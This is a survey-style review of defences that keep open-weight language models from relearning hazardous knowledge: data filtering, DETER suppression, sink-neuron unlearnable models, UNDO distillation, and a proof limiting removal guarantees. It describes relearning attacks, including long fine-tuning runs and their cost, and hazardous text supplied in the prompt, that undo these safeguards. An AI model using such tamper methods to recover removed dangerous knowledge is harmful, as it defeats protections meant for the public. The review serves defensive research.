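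| Model | WMDP biology, harder to guess | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and the weaker one by 0.1, while TAR lowered it by more than ten on average. Some of the filters' loss is in biology, where the developer would expect it. On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed only 42% of the model's accuracy above chance. The filtered models may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology, or from clues left in the options after the repair. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain their lower scores, because practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each.

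O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, a much longer attack than those in earlier work. They report that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as unfiltered models protected by rerouting, with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the rerouting but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

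Before any attack, rerouting and filtering were closer, with rerouting scoring lower on multiple choice but higher when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues did not include RMU, and they left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to run reliably. The newer methods that barely lower MMLU haven't been tested against an attack this long either.

Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable text to be the bigger obstacle, because building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and collecting truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much a cheaper, lower-quality collection would weaken the attack.

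### What a filter can't do

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular paper's abstract. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, but those that had also gone through rerouting failed, which is the best reason to unlearn after filtering. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

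How much this matters depends on what the user already has. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by connecting the model to a restricted library only for vetted scientists.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. This may be because a model needs particular documents to learn a precise scientific fact, but can pick up rudeness or compliance from almost anywhere.

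Filtering pretraining data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. If the developer later finds a gap in the blocklist, they have to pretrain again to close it. One run at this modest scale took about 15,600 processor-hours.

### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

Some text about an unwanted subject will get past any filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the discarded documents to push against whatever the model learns from the rest. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and removed the most medical documents until these made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the most medical of the discarded documents less likely. In simplified form, with step size $\eta$, the two updates are

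$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The second update is plain gradient ascent, which tends to wreck a finished model. Here the ordinary steps in between can repair the damage.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering hides both individual medical words and whole passages.

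| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The timing of the suppression matters a lot. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents to the finished 521-million-parameter model, the attacker needed only about 5% more tokens than after filtering alone.

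In absolute terms, however, both attacks were short: at the attacker's batch size, 2.09 million tokens is about 51 training steps, and the filtered model needed only two or three. These counts are far below the 10,000 steps in the biology experiments, but the two tests measure different things. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model caught up on PubMed text, it was no better at medical questions than before the attack, so it had probably learned how medical papers are written but little medicine.

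DETER's lead is smaller on medical questions. In the longest attacks on the two largest models, it stayed ahead of ordinary filtering but ended level with token filtering. The twentyfold figure therefore probably overstates how much harder DETER makes it to teach the model medical facts.

General capability fell only slightly, with prediction loss on general text 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's at one billion parameters. Biology, the nearest subject that the model was supposed to keep, declined more. The DETER model typically gave each token of a correct biology answer about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, compared with 64% after filtering alone.

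To trace the trade-off, Glarou and Jaggi varied $c$ in models up to 521 million parameters, starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining. Raising $c$ at first made the models much harder to fine-tune at little cost. Beyond a certain strength, the general loss kept climbing and resistance hardly improved. The curve became more favourable with size:

| Parameters | Increase in general loss | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering |
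|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.03 | 3.7 times |
| 224 million | 0.04 | 6.8 times |
| 521 million | 0.04 | 16.0 times |

These are single points from the three curves, at moderate strengths. Starting suppression late made the models more resistant to relearning than suppressing from the beginning, but in the largest of the three models it also harmed biology performance more.

DETER adds about 2% to the computation. It also uses between a third and a half more memory, because it keeps separate running averages of the gradients for learning and for suppression. When learning and suppression shared one set of averages, the models' predictions on biology text collapsed. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet compared DETER with TAR or tried it on hazardous knowledge, and they pretrained each model only once.

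### Models built to be unlearnable

Filtering and DETER both require the developer to decide in advance what the model should not know. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) postpones part of that decision. It divides the neurons in each MLP into a shared *backbone*, which is active on all text, and a pool of *sinks*. Each source of text activates its own small, random set of sinks, which the program regenerates from the source's name when needed.

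A one-billion-parameter model of this kind was trained on Wikipedia, with each of the roughly six million articles treated as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks. Each article used 100 of the sinks, so two articles shared only one or two per layer on average.

Suppose a fact appears in a single article. Training on that article updates both the backbone and the article's sinks to predict the fact. All the other articles then disturb the backbone, but only about one in 80 of them disturbs any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, and once the model predicts it correctly, the backbone learns little more about it. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the backbone.

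To unlearn an article, the developer leaves its sinks off or permanently sets them to zero, with no further training. The model then lost most facts found only in that article, but its recall of shared facts barely changed, much as in a model retrained without the article. In a separate test, a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps failed to undo the removal of the Harry Potter books.

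The design adds one multiplication to each MLP during training, and Ghosal and colleagues found no loss on general benchmarks. But each layer needs 8,500 neurons, although any one passage uses only 600.

Hazardous biology would be harder to remove than a single article. Many papers repeat the same facts, and this design stores repeated facts in the backbone, so switching off one paper's sinks doesn't remove them. The developer would have to label the whole subject as one source before training, which takes much the same work as filtering. A single training run could then produce a full model for vetted scientists and a reduced one for everybody else. The developer would have to set the sinks to zero in the public copy, since anyone with the weights could otherwise turn them back on.

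### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer whose model is already trained can instead use *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can learn an unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting the knowledge hidden in that model's weights.

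Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until the two made nearly identical predictions in both languages. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained from random weights to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's predictions therefore didn't show how much Korean its weights still held.

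Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save some of this, Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement. If a weight is 2, the noise is 1, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the damaged weight is $0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86$. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair longer.

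In the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. The method still takes far more computation than RMU.

The results on WMDP were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter before the repair. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they stopped the repair too early, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Many companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, and for them, applying unlearning to the large model first would add little cost.

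### Why an absence of information isn't enough

Deeb and Roger's standard for true removal is that the weights reveal nothing about the answer. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that a model meeting this standard is not necessarily slow to relearn.

Their example has a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $-1$ or $1$, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. An attacker who has some correct answers minimises the loss

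$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

At $a = 0$ the slope is $-1$. One step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time.

A second example shows that the amount of information in a model determines little about how easily it relearns. Let the output be $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The models at $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ behave identically on release and contain equally little information. From $(0, 1)$, one step of gradient descent again gives a perfect model. At $(0, 0)$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

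A large model trained on data filtered to remove virology could resemble the first case if it already knew enough biology to learn virology quickly. But the attacker in the proof has the correct answers to train on. Unlearning that meets Deeb and Roger's standard still protects arbitrary facts, such as dates, from an attacker who doesn't have those answers. Rosati and colleagues likewise present their result as a limit on what a developer can guarantee, and accept that filtering and unlearning may be useful in practice.

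They also retested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, depending on the fine-tuning conditions. In their introduction they treat the original resistance as an artefact, but they later limit that conclusion to their own runs, which lasted fewer than 300 updates. Those runs are too short to overturn the 10,000-step result, but their findings make the size of filtering's advantage less certain.

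### Dangerous and general capability

Filtering assumes that a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. The AI company Thinking Machines calls this "still an open research question" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). It doubts the assumption because a capable model may be able to reason its way to what the filter removed, and because the boundary between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurred to separate them. The company still considers the early evidence good enough to keep trying.

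Thinking Machines did not rely on such a separation when it released its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them, including after fine-tuning meant to bring out their worst capabilities, and judged them unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The existing experiments can't settle whether a model could recover filtered knowledge by reasoning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored under 45% on MMLU, and DETER's largest model has about a billion parameters. These models are unlikely to work out much virology on their own, but a frontier model might.
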